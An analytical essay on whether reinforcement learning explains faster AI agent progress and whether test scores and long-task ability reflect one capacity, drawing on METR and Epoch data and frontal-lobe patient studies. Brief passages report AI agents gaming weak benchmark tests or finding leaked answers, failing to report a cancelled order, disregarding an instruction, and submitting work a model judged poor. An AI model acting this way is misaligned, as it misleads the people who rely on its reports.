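The reward depended only on whether the bug was fixed at the end, and nobody told the model that reproducing a bug was a good idea. Developers' methods work on the same principle, but they are more gradual, and most also make the choices in failed attempts less likely.

This kind of training can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. If the agent never reproduced a bug, training could not strengthen that step, and if it never fixed one, it would never earn a reward.

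### Why long tasks are harder to learn from

Rewards become rare as tasks get longer. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each of ten stages completes the whole task about once in 1,024 attempts. Failed attempts get no reward, whether they fail at the first stage or the last.

Any one choice also tends to matter less to the outcome of a longer task, so its effect is harder to detect. If reproducing the bug raises success from 30% to 60%, about 20 attempts with that step and 20 without it are enough for the difference to be twice its standard error. If a choice raises success only from 30% to 31%, about 17,000 attempts of each kind are needed, and each attempt at a long task takes a lot of compute.

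The simplest method gives every step in an attempt the same credit. Chen and colleagues point out that this rewards and penalises steps that did not cause the result. Training discourages all 50 steps when an agent takes 49 good ones and then a single fatal one. If the agent makes a mistake and later repairs it, training encourages the mistake along with the repair. Notes are especially hard to credit, because a note saved early in a task helps only if a later step uses it.

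Researchers have tried giving credit to segments of an attempt, comparing related attempts to see where they diverged, and rewarding individual steps directly. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Lightman and colleagues on mathematics problems, in which marking every step worked significantly better than marking only the final answer. But the experiment used 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, which would be far too expensive to repeat for every kind of work an agent does. Automatic markers are cheaper, but without some outside check they tend to reward steps that merely look right.

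These difficulties give developers a reason to train mostly on short tasks, or on long tasks that a program can check at many points. A port such as Bun's is close to ideal as a long training task because it has automatic tests.

### Did reinforcement learning cause the speed-up?

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering. The timing fits METR's results. The longest time horizons hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024, but had jumped by early 2025.

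Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same break in four measures of progress. It fitted eight trends to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the later data. On three of the measures (Epoch's capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best trend overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

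The fourth measure, which came from WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on those conditions. If so, WeirdML is a rough control group, and progress sped up only where developers had applied the new training. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. WeirdML horizons have also grown quickly overall. If that growth was steady, models were already improving fast at these problems before the new training spread.

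The main rival explanation is that models began to use much more computing power for each answer. *METR Time Horizons* notes that Ord considers this the main cause of recent progress. Its effect is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning, which taught models to make good use of long reasoning. Researchers could try to separate the two by comparing models trained with and without reinforcement learning, giving each the same number of tokens to work with.

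Spending more on training seems a weaker explanation. According to *METR Time Horizons*, training compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as horizons. Horizons then began growing much faster, but the growth in computing costs did not speed up. ryan_greenblatt also observed in August 2025 that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced a very large jump.

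The same observation limits how much we can attribute to reinforcement learning, since developers had greatly scaled that up too. Greenblatt estimated that horizons were growing only about 50% faster in 2025 than they had historically. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizons had returned to their old pace after o3, which would mean the new training produced a one-off gain. METR's 50% horizons, at least, were still growing fast in November 2026.

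The unevenness that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's scale may exaggerate how much growth in time horizons has sped up. But it can't explain the speed-up in Epoch's capabilities index or its mathematics index, because neither measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans.

AI systems that help with AI research may have caused a later speed-up, but not the one in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report on Anthropic. The report estimates that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made it easier to turn research effort into better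 models.

Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the faster progress in 2024. It was new at that scale, and progress sped up in the fields where it is easiest to apply. But it came with longer reasoning, and we can't tell from the timing how much it would have achieved without that.

### Training the same model in different ways

Trends over time can't isolate the effect of training, because the models being compared differ in many other ways. A controlled experiment would train some copies of a model on tasks with many steps and others on the same amount of short questions. If only the copies trained on long tasks got better at them, and all the copies kept the same exam scores, the improvement must have come from practice rather than extra knowledge. Testing the copies on an unfamiliar kind of long task would show whether the skill transfers.

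Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, in which reasoning protected Qwen3 models from the effect of their earlier mistakes, is only a partial test of how much training matters. The models trained to reason also produced more text before each answer, so they differed in both training and the amount of computation they used.

Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether training for long tasks makes agents more reliable, partly because the benchmarks have faults. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether agents can fix real problems in public software projects. In 33% of the passing fixes that were inspected, the solution was already in the problem report or its comments, and another 31% passed only because the tests were weak. Excluding both kinds cut one leading system's score from 12.5% to 4.0%. Agents have improved greatly since then, but a higher score after training could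 still mean that a model has learned to find leaked answers or satisfy weak tests.

Results from one model also may not apply to another. Chen and colleagues describe experiments with tool-using agents in which smaller models benefited from rewards introduced in stages and from more exploration, while larger models learned faster from simpler, frequent rewards. They also cite a case in which training a model to search made it worse at following instructions, a loss that a study measuring only search would have missed.

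### METR's judgment tasks

Kinniment and colleagues intended METR's November 2026 update as evidence on how far AI can speed up AI research, which takes judgment as well as programming. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

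The models had still improved. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A model can evidently clear METR's bar without being useful to its staff. We can't calculate a growth rate from two verbal grades, so we can't tell whether judgment is improving more slowly than programming or started from a lower level.

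It is hard to reward a model for designing good evaluations or making good philosophical arguments. Someone has to build an evaluation, run it on several models and see whether anyone learns anything new from the results, which could take weeks. There is no comparable test for a philosophical argument, so it presumably has to be judged by people's opinions. A model might then be penalized for unusual opinions as well as bad ones.

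The results therefore fit the training-emphasis explanation, which predicts that the gap will persist where developers can't easily reward success, but they also fit the simpler explanation that these tasks are hard. The finding about evaluations would be more informative if we knew what share of human designs the same staff would call useful, since many of those probably fail too. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

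### A search for what makes a task easy for models

If training builds skill at particular kinds of task, agents should do better on tasks that resemble their training than on other tasks of the same length. In 2026 a researcher looked for this effect in METR's data on four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The researcher compared each model's success rate on a task with the rate predicted by the model's time-horizon curve. A higher rate than predicted meant the task was easier for the model than expected for its length.

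The researcher then had GPT-5.4 explore each task's files and answer about 25 yes-or-no questions about the task. These included whether the task was close to what developers train models on, whether the agent could easily check its own score, whether it could improve its work in small steps, and whether the task required a new idea.

Almost none of the characteristics predicted which tasks were easier. The three that the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. The only other one that stood out was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. Those tasks were barely easier, and on only one of the three statistical measures.

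This is weak evidence against the training explanation, because the confidence intervals were wide and a program could grade every task in the suite. Most tasks came from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, so the analysis compared tasks that developers train for heavily with similar ones, and could not compare porting a program with designing a chart. It also relied on GPT-5.4's guesses about what other models' training contained, and errors in the human completion times would have added noise to the measure of difficulty. The researcher still believes that models perform unevenly even within METR's tasks, and suspects that the main reasons are similarity to training and the chance to improve in small steps.

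### A general ability or skill at familiar tasks?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all of METR's two-to-four-hour tasks, most of which were cybersecurity contests. This may reflect a narrow set of skills. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Anthropic had been cautious about teaching hacking, which people can use for attack as well as defence. If so, the model's time horizon was short partly because Anthropic chose not to train those skills. But the post offers no direct evidence about the model's training.

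Models have also improved at long tasks that don't look much like programming, such as running a simulated business for a year or working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. This is easier to explain if training on some long tasks teaches habits, such as writing down results, testing a guess and trying something else when it fails, that help with other long tasks. However, developers can also build simulated businesses and games to train models on, so improvement on these tasks doesn't prove that skills transfer from other kinds of training.

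"Tasks like those a model was trained on" is too broad a category to predict success well, since OpenAI's agents failed most of their complex coding tasks. Quick checks also help in two ways that are hard to separate, because developers can use them to reward the model during training and the agent can use them to track its progress during a task. Claude might have ported Bun successfully because it had practised similar work or because it could use the test results to correct its mistakes.

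Training has probably built both general habits of planning and checking and knowledge of what counts as good work in particular fields. The habits seem to transfer fairly widely, but the knowledge seems to transfer less. GPT-6 Astra's competent but misinterpreted pilot experiment for Epoch fits this description. If this is right, practice on more long programming tasks would make agents more persistent and better organised, but would help them less with choosing research questions.

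### Is poor judgment a lack of agency?

Models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did, even though the task doesn't require tools, a long plan or persistence. If the models' scores really were worse and not just unusual, they were less able to solve a kind of problem, which is a shortfall of intelligence. Poor judgment can still look like a lack of agency, because deciding what is worth doing is part of pursuing a goal. The forks in *The Tasteful Agent* also suggest a shortfall of intelligence. Researchers presented the models with each decision, so the models didn't choose poorly because they failed to notice it.

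The failure to design useful evaluations is harder to classify. A model may be unable to tell a good design from a bad one, or it may not apply that ability to its own work. METR could test this by mixing a model's designs with other people's and asking the model to rank them all. If it ranked them much as METR's staff did but kept submitting weak designs, the problem would be self-monitoring, which Chai and Railton count as part of agency. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 identified its solution to a programming task as poor and submitted it anyway. If the model ranked its weak designs highly, more persistence would not help, because it would be working towards the wrong result.

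## Do test scores and autonomous performance reflect one ability or two?

Language models that score higher on tests can usually do longer tasks on their own, and a single number for each model predicts both fairly well. This could be because both depend on one ability, or because developers have improved two abilities at the same time. Neuropsychologists face a similar problem with patients who do well on intelligence tests after a brain injury but can't organise an afternoon of errands. They have rules for deciding when such a pattern shows two separate abilities.

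### What a gap between two scores can show

In a dissociation, one capacity is intact while another is impaired or absent. In a single dissociation, one subject does well on task A and badly on task B. This may be because the tasks depend on different capacities, or just because B is harder.

One ability can easily produce a large gap. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D:

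Score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, and α sets how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose α is 1, an exam has difficulty 0 and a set of long tasks has difficulty 3. A model with capability 2 scores 88% on the exam and 27% on the long tasks. When its capability rises to 4, it scores 98% and 73%. The gap narrows from 61 points to 25, although the formula contains only one ability.

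A double dissociation adds a second case with the opposite pattern, as in these invented scores:

| Invented model | Exam | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% |
| Model B | 70% | 50% |

Model A beats Model B on the exam but not on the long tasks. If both scores rose with a single ability, the model with more of that ability would do better on both, however hard or easy each test was.

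Reversals in model rankings are stronger evidence, but researchers still dispute how much they prove. Comparing enough models on enough tests will produce some by chance. A real reversal shows that something besides a single ability affects the scores, but that could be skill at reading screenshots or practice with a particular program rather than agency.

### High IQs and unfinished errands

One of the best-known human cases is a patient called EVR, whom Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, EVR was a successful accountant before damage to the lower and inner parts of the frontal lobes. EVR's intellect and memory stayed above average afterwards, but EVR went through two divorces in two years, drifted from job to job, and went bankrupt after a risky venture with a partner of doubtful reputation. Choosing a restaurant could take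 EVR two hours or more.

*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes two tests of three patients with frontal lobe injuries who scored well on intelligence, language and perception. In one test, a patient had 15 minutes to divide among six simple tasks, choosing when to switch and following a few rules about order and timing. In the other, the patient ran errands on a shopping street, such as buying a brown loaf, while spending as little money as possible.

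All three patients had severe difficulties, and they typically spent too long on individual tasks. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and low motivation as causes. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not recall it later without a cue in front of them. The shopping agent failed in a similar way when it found a cancelled order's total, then went back to the video games without reporting it.

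Healthy people can run errands, so the patients' trouble can't simply mean that errands are harder than intelligence tests. Language models have no equivalent comparison group to show how well a model with a given exam score should do on a long task. Using people as the standard assumes that the same things are hard for people and models, which is often false.

### Which kind of intelligence did the patients keep?

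Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, such as vocabulary and general knowledge, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the IQ test that clinicians used most, relied heavily on crystallised intelligence. *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Duncan, Burgess and Emslie, 1995) found impairments of 20 to 60 points on tests of fluid intelligence in frontal lobe patients with superior Wechsler IQs. On this account, the patients had lost a good deal of intelligence, and the Wechsler test had missed the loss because it mostly measured what they had learned before the injury.

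Duncan's wider theory makes intelligence hard to separate from planning. *Binet's Error* explains that, in this theory, the frontal lobes arrange goals into hierarchies, keep them active and check progress towards them, and general intelligence largely consists of doing this well. Duncan also devised a task to measure "goal neglect". Participants watch pairs of letters and digits flash past, and must report only the letters on one side and switch sides when they see a cue. Some fail to follow these rules even though they understand and remember them. The email agent did something similar when it answered an outside enquiry even though the instruction not to was still in its context.

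Later studies support part of Duncan's reply. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of working out the missing piece of a pattern. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people. But *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* cites work by Tranel and colleagues that found no link between frontal damage and scores on a similar matrix test, and calls the issue controversial.

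Low fluid intelligence also explains some frontal deficits much better than others. Roca, Parr and colleagues, in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, found that it fully explains patients' poor results at card sorting, where they have to discover a hidden sorting rule. Roca, Manes and colleagues (2013), in *Intelligence and executive functions in frontotemporal dementia*, describe other tests, including multitasking, on which patients still do badly after their scores are corrected for general intelligence.

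This second group includes the tests closest to the errands. In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) asked 32 patients and 30 healthy people to imagine a job interview at a hotel. They had nine minutes for three sorting jobs, such as putting invoices into piles by vendor. Nobody could finish any of the jobs in that time, so the aim was to spend about three minutes on each. A clock faced away from the participants, but they could check it whenever they liked.

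The patients did substantially worse on this and two other new tests, and their fluid intelligence did not explain why. But their deficits on the three tests were not strongly correlated, as they should have been if the patients had lost a single capacity for organising behaviour. Smith and colleagues suggest that complex tasks are sensitive to brain damage simply because they have many interacting parts, any of which can go wrong. If the same is true of models, an agent's failures at long tasks may not come from lacking a single ability that we could call agency.

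### Did exams hide a similar weakness in models?

Duncan's reply fits the models of late 2025 fairly well. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, where learned knowledge helps a great deal, but 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles. A weakness at new problems, which science exams didn't reveal, could therefore explain its very low score on the Remote Labor Index.

Trouble with new puzzles is a weaker explanation for the failures of late-2026 models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games when it had a suitable scaffold, but it still did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

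*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models on adapted versions of the tests psychologists give to patients. On text matrix problems, GPT-5 got 54% right in the multiple-choice version, compared with 43% for a group of nine people. On picture matrix problems, it got about 28%, compared with 81% for people in earlier research. People did better with pictures and GPT-5 did better with text, which is a double dissociation. It shows a difference in how people and models handle images, but is not evidence about whether intelligence and agency are separate.

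Another of the tests resembles a small long-horizon task. The model opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens, and has to avoid boxes that earlier moves have shown to be empty. The researchers supplied the full history of moves, so the model didn't have to remember anything. On the hardest picture version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1, while people without the history scored 0.88. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models have trouble using information they already have, whereas people have trouble remembering it. But GPT-5's main problem was probably reading the pictures, because its score rose to 0.99 when the researchers added text and to 1 with text alone.

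### Looking for models with opposite strengths

A double dissociation in models would require one model that leads on tests and another that leads on long tasks. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 offer only weak evidence of this. Gemini beat GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2 by 31.1% to 9.9%, while GPT-5 beat Gemini on the Remote Labor Index by 1.7% to 1.25%. But GPT-5's lead is four successes to three on 240 projects, and it could have disappeared if one evaluator had judged one project differently.

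Ho and colleagues found larger reversals when they compared models' actual scores with what their formula predicted. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which tests vision. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimised their models for different things. The results show a difference between programming and vision more clearly than one between autonomous performance and knowledge.

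Model rankings can also reverse between two long tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index as GPT-6 Astra but earned much less on Vending-Bench 2. If a reversal were enough to establish separate abilities, we would need one ability for freelance projects and another for running a vending business. It is more plausible that each task requires some particular skills, such as bargaining, in addition to whatever the two have in common. The same could be true of any reversal between an exam and a long task.

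### What factor analysis finds across models

Looking for pairs makes it easy to pick out flukes. Factor analysis instead uses a whole table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. It estimates how few hidden quantities, called factors, could account for the correlations between tests. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If two tests share only one factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings.

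Haznitrama and colleagues ran a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The loadings below are theirs. Squaring a loading gives the share of that benchmark's variation that the factor explains.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 0.94 | 89% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks done by typing commands into a computer | 0.83 | 70% |
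| τ-bench | Conversations that require tools | 0.82 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions at the edge of academic knowledge | 0.77 | 59% |

The loadings imply that GPQA has a correlation of 0.79 with Terminal-Bench (0.94 × 0.83), an agent task, but only 0.72 with Humanity's Last Exam. If exams measured one ability and agent tasks another, the two exams should correlate more strongly with each other than with the agent tasks.

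But a factor analysis can only find abilities that several of its tests share, and just two of these ten benchmarks require a model to act over many turns. The general factor leaves about 30% of the variation in Terminal-Bench scores unexplained. Some of that is noise, and some could be a separate ability that the other benchmarks don't test. If Terminal-Bench and τ-bench correlate well above the 0.68 that their loadings imply, that would suggest they share an ability beyond the general factor.

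### Predicting agents' scores from ordinary tests

If acting requires something that ordinary tests miss, those tests should be poor at predicting agents' scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, began by applying principal component analysis to ordinary benchmark scores for 77 models. This method, which is related to factor analysis, finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component was close to an average of all the tests and captured nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together, the three captured about 97%.

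They then used these components to predict results on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They fitted the formula to weaker models and held back the best ones (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard). The formula predicted the held-back models' scores accurately, even though those scores were more than ten points higher than any it had been fitted to.

This counts against the idea that agents in 2023 and 2024 needed a separate ability that ordinary tests didn't measure at all. But there were only three predictions, and the formula used three components, so the result does not show that a single ability was enough. The programming test also had a large weight in both predictions, so a model that knew a lot but programmed badly would have had a low predicted score.

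*APTBench* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its comparison, general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming poorly predicted results on Terminal-Bench and on a customer-service benchmark. A few models, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, did well across agent benchmarks, which the paper takes as a sign of a universal "agentic ability".

Both results could occur with one ability if the older tests had become too easy to measure it. The models Ruan and colleagues studied ranged from very weak ones to GPT-4, and their ordinary scores varied enormously. By 2025, leading models' scores on the older tests had converged near the top, so those scores could predict little.

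### A second component tied to agentic tasks

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to the data behind the capabilities index. The first component captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. A second, much smaller component gave high weights to TheAgentCompany's simulated office and OSWorld's computer tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics.

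A colleague recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, led by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Sonnet was therefore better at agentic tasks, relative to its other results, than GPT-5 was. Sonnet was not necessarily the better agent, because GPT-5 had a far higher general score.

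This is the closest match to a separate agentic ability in the benchmark data, but the evidence for it is weak. The component was only slightly larger than components in random data of the same shape, and the researcher had to estimate many missing scores from similar models. If one company's products make up one end of a dimension, the dimension may reflect that company's priorities as much as a basic division among abilities.

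Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, but every score rises because customers want all the abilities and developers work on them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

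Analyses from 2026 have not settled how many underlying abilities, or factors, explain models' scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that scores on 14 benchmarks across 39 models were all positively correlated, as in human intelligence tests. But the correlation between writing code and answering hard knowledge questions was only 0.04. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that such studies conflict because their models and tests aren't diverse enough. It cites two earlier studies, one of which found three factors and the other only one.

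In August 2026, researchers extended the capabilities index by using four skills instead of one and adding groups of people to the data. One skill reflected scientific knowledge, and another reflected agentic work such as the tasks in the Remote Labor Index. The best models were above every human group on science but had only just reached the level of a skilled generalist on agentic work. Four skills predicted scores much better than one. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the analysis did not identify a unique set of skills without added assumptions about how people and successive models should rank.

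### How closely does the capabilities index track time horizons?

METR's time horizons allow a more direct comparison between general scores and long tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating a model's capability to the logarithm of its horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would mean the predictions accounted for all the variation. GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for individual benchmarks was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons worse than guessing the average, so a test that resembles METR's tasks isn't always a better predictor than an exam.

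Their formula is horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58), in minutes. Applied to their published capability scores, it gives these predictions:

| Model | Capability (C) | Predicted horizon | METR's estimate, original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

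Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 50% longer than predicted, and GPT-5's was about 25% shorter. We would expect both differences from Epoch AI's second component. But they are small compared with METR's margins of error, and GPT-5's estimate rose to 214 minutes on METR's newer tasks, which is above the prediction.

Claude Opus 4.5 later exceeded its predicted horizon by a wider margin. AIGazine reports that the index predicted horizons of about 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Opus 4.5. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 50 minutes. A prediction based on a general score can therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly two for a particular model, equivalent to roughly three to four months of progress at the recent rate.

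The relation seems to have held over a much larger range. Epoch AI says that when the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. GPT-5 scores 150 on the current scale and GPT-6 Astra scores 169, so Astra's horizon should be 3.8 doublings longer, or about 14 times as long. That works out to 32 hours using METR's original estimate for GPT-5 and 50 hours using the newer one. Astra can reportedly finish tasks that take about a working week, which is between those two figures.

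The relation is even tighter within one company. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (2026) found that the version of the index Anthropic publishes matched the 50% horizons of Claude models with an R² above 0.99. But successive models from one company probably have similar strengths, so looking only at Claude removes much of the variation that could reveal a second ability.

The relation between Anthropic's index and METR's horizons has been partly tested on one new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The index implied an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version. The follow-up, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, lowered the prediction to 4.6 hours and pointed out that Anthropic's score was for the later, released version. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on cybersecurity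 tasks, so the prediction may have missed because the score and the measured horizon came from different versions.

These results are weaker evidence for one ability than the R² values suggest, because the index combines exams with agentic benchmarks such as OSWorld and TheAgentCompany. It therefore predicts performance on long tasks partly from performance on other long tasks. GPQA's 0.75 is a fairer measure of how well knowledge predicts horizons. The close match that Nguyen and Fithian found between METR's horizons and a single ability score isn't conclusive either, because both come from the same METR tasks.

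### Two abilities that grow together

Newer language models tend to be better at everything, so a correlation between test scores and autonomous performance across models would not by itself show that both reflect one ability. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are strongly correlated between the ages of two and sixteen because both increase with age.

Suppose that knowledge and long-task ability both improve with a model's release date but otherwise have nothing to do with each other. Let T be the spread among models that comes from the shared trend and S the spread that comes from each ability's independent variation. The correlation between the two abilities is:

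r = T² / (T² + S²)

Among models released over several years, the trend dominates. If T is three times S, the correlation is 0.9. Among models released within a few months of each other, T might be only half of S, and the correlation would be 0.2. The same two abilities would therefore look almost identical or nearly unrelated, depending on the range of release dates.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for different types. The METR horizons it used run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that this helps explain why METR's horizons correlate so well with other benchmarks even though current models do differ on them.

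The number of models also overstates the amount of evidence, because the 156 models in Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis came from far fewer developers, who train on much of the same text and quickly adopt one another's methods. Lewis notes that a human ability test may draw on hundreds of questions, each tried on thousands of people, whereas the capabilities index covers roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have results on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

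Even if both measures show a speed-up, one may not independently confirm the other. *METR Time Horizons* uses the capabilities index to check METR's finding that progress accelerated in 2024. Lewis replies that researchers released many new benchmarks at about that time, mainly for mathematics, programming and reasoning, where the new reasoning models were strong. These benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so steady progress could look faster. METR's scale may have a similar fault where it moves from very short tasks to longer ones, so the index and the horizons could agree partly because they share an error.

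A strong general factor is compatible with jagged intelligence. In The Yale Review, Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. The correlations in this section show that, across models, those with better exam results usually do better on long tasks too, but they don't show that any model is equally good at both by human standards. In the earlier example with one ability, a model scored 88% on the exam and 27% on the long tasks.

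These correlations make the strong dissociation reading harder to defend, because models that lacked a capacity for agency should not have improved on long tasks so closely in step with their test scores. The correlations are much weaker evidence against the view that models have two separate abilities that developers have trained together. A better test would compare models that different developers released within the same few months, using several exams and several kinds of long task. If the same models consistently did better than their exam scores predicted across different long tasks, such as running a shop and completing freelance projects, that would be good evidence of a second ability.

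## Is failure at long tasks a failure of agency?

Correlations between scores can't settle whether language models are agents, because the answer also depends on what it takes to be one. Someone who thinks that models have intelligence without agency could argue from their failures like this:

1. Language models are intelligent.
2. An agent has to be able to pursue goals over long periods.
3. Language models fail at long tasks, so they cannot pursue goals over long periods.
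4. Therefore, language models are intelligent but are not agents.

The weakest step in this argument is the inference that a system that fails at a task is unable to pursue a goal, since a system can pursue a goal and still fail. The claims about intelligence and agency are also doubtful.

### Definitions of intelligence that include agency

If intelligence means knowledge and reasoning, high exam scores are good evidence that models have it. (Floridi, who grants them agency but not intelligence, would disagree because he thinks intelligence also requires understanding.) The scores are weaker evidence under a definition that many AI researchers use. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) identified what experts' definitions of human intelligence had in common and turned it into a measure for any system, including dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They examined more than 70 definitions,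 according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and settled on this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

They also gave it a mathematical form, which adds up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The environment supplies the reward, so the goal is part of the environment. Nobody can compute this sum exactly, but it shows what the definition implies.

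An exam question is an environment that ends after one action. A model that answered every question correctly but failed at anything longer would earn full reward in these short environments and little in longer ones. It would score lower than a system that managed both, and under Legg and Hutter's definition that difference is a lack of intelligence. It would also be contradictory to conclude that models are intelligent without being agents, because the definition applies only to agents. However, Legg and Hutter use "agent" very broadly, for anything that receives information and rewards and responds with actions, so even a chatbot counts.

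Anyone defending the argument must therefore reject this definition, and there is some reason to. Legg and Hutter relied on rewards partly because an examiner can't explain a test to a rat. They admit that this mixes up the ability to work out what a task is with the ability to do it, since an animal may fail only because it never understood the task. Language models can read instructions, so an examiner can test their reasoning without this problem.

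Removing goals from intelligence altogether is harder. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter paper by the same pair, points out that an agent with no objective would show no observable intelligence. Even an exam answer shows intelligence only because it serves the aim of answering the question. But that aim may last only a few seconds, and it can come from the examiner.

Reasoning may itself be a kind of action. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong contrasts deliberately working through a problem with having the solution pop up while the mind wanders. Only the first is something a person does. If the same is true of models, a model that tries one approach to a proof, drops it and tries another is already exercising some agency. Wong accepts that some animals act without advanced reasoning, but points out that this does not show advanced reasoning can exist without agency.

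### How long does an agent have to keep going?

The philosopher Michael Bratman's work gives the best support for the claim that agency requires pursuing goals over time. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he argued that "we are planning creatures" who often settle in advance what to do, in reply to the many philosophers who had tried to explain intentions as combinations of desires and beliefs. Bratman (1987) treats an intention as part of a plan that is still incomplete.

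Suppose someone decides on Monday to paint the kitchen on Saturday. They now have to work out how to get the paint by Friday. The decision also rules out some options, such as a weekend away, and saves effort, because they don't have to decide again each morning whether to paint. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) describes three norms for such plans. They should be consistent, include the means to their ends, and be stable over time.

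Stability here means a reasonable resistance to reconsidering intentions. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, argues that people need it because they have limited resources and must coordinate with others, and that it often depends more on habit than on deliberation. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, adds plasticity as a norm, since a good planner must also be able to adapt.

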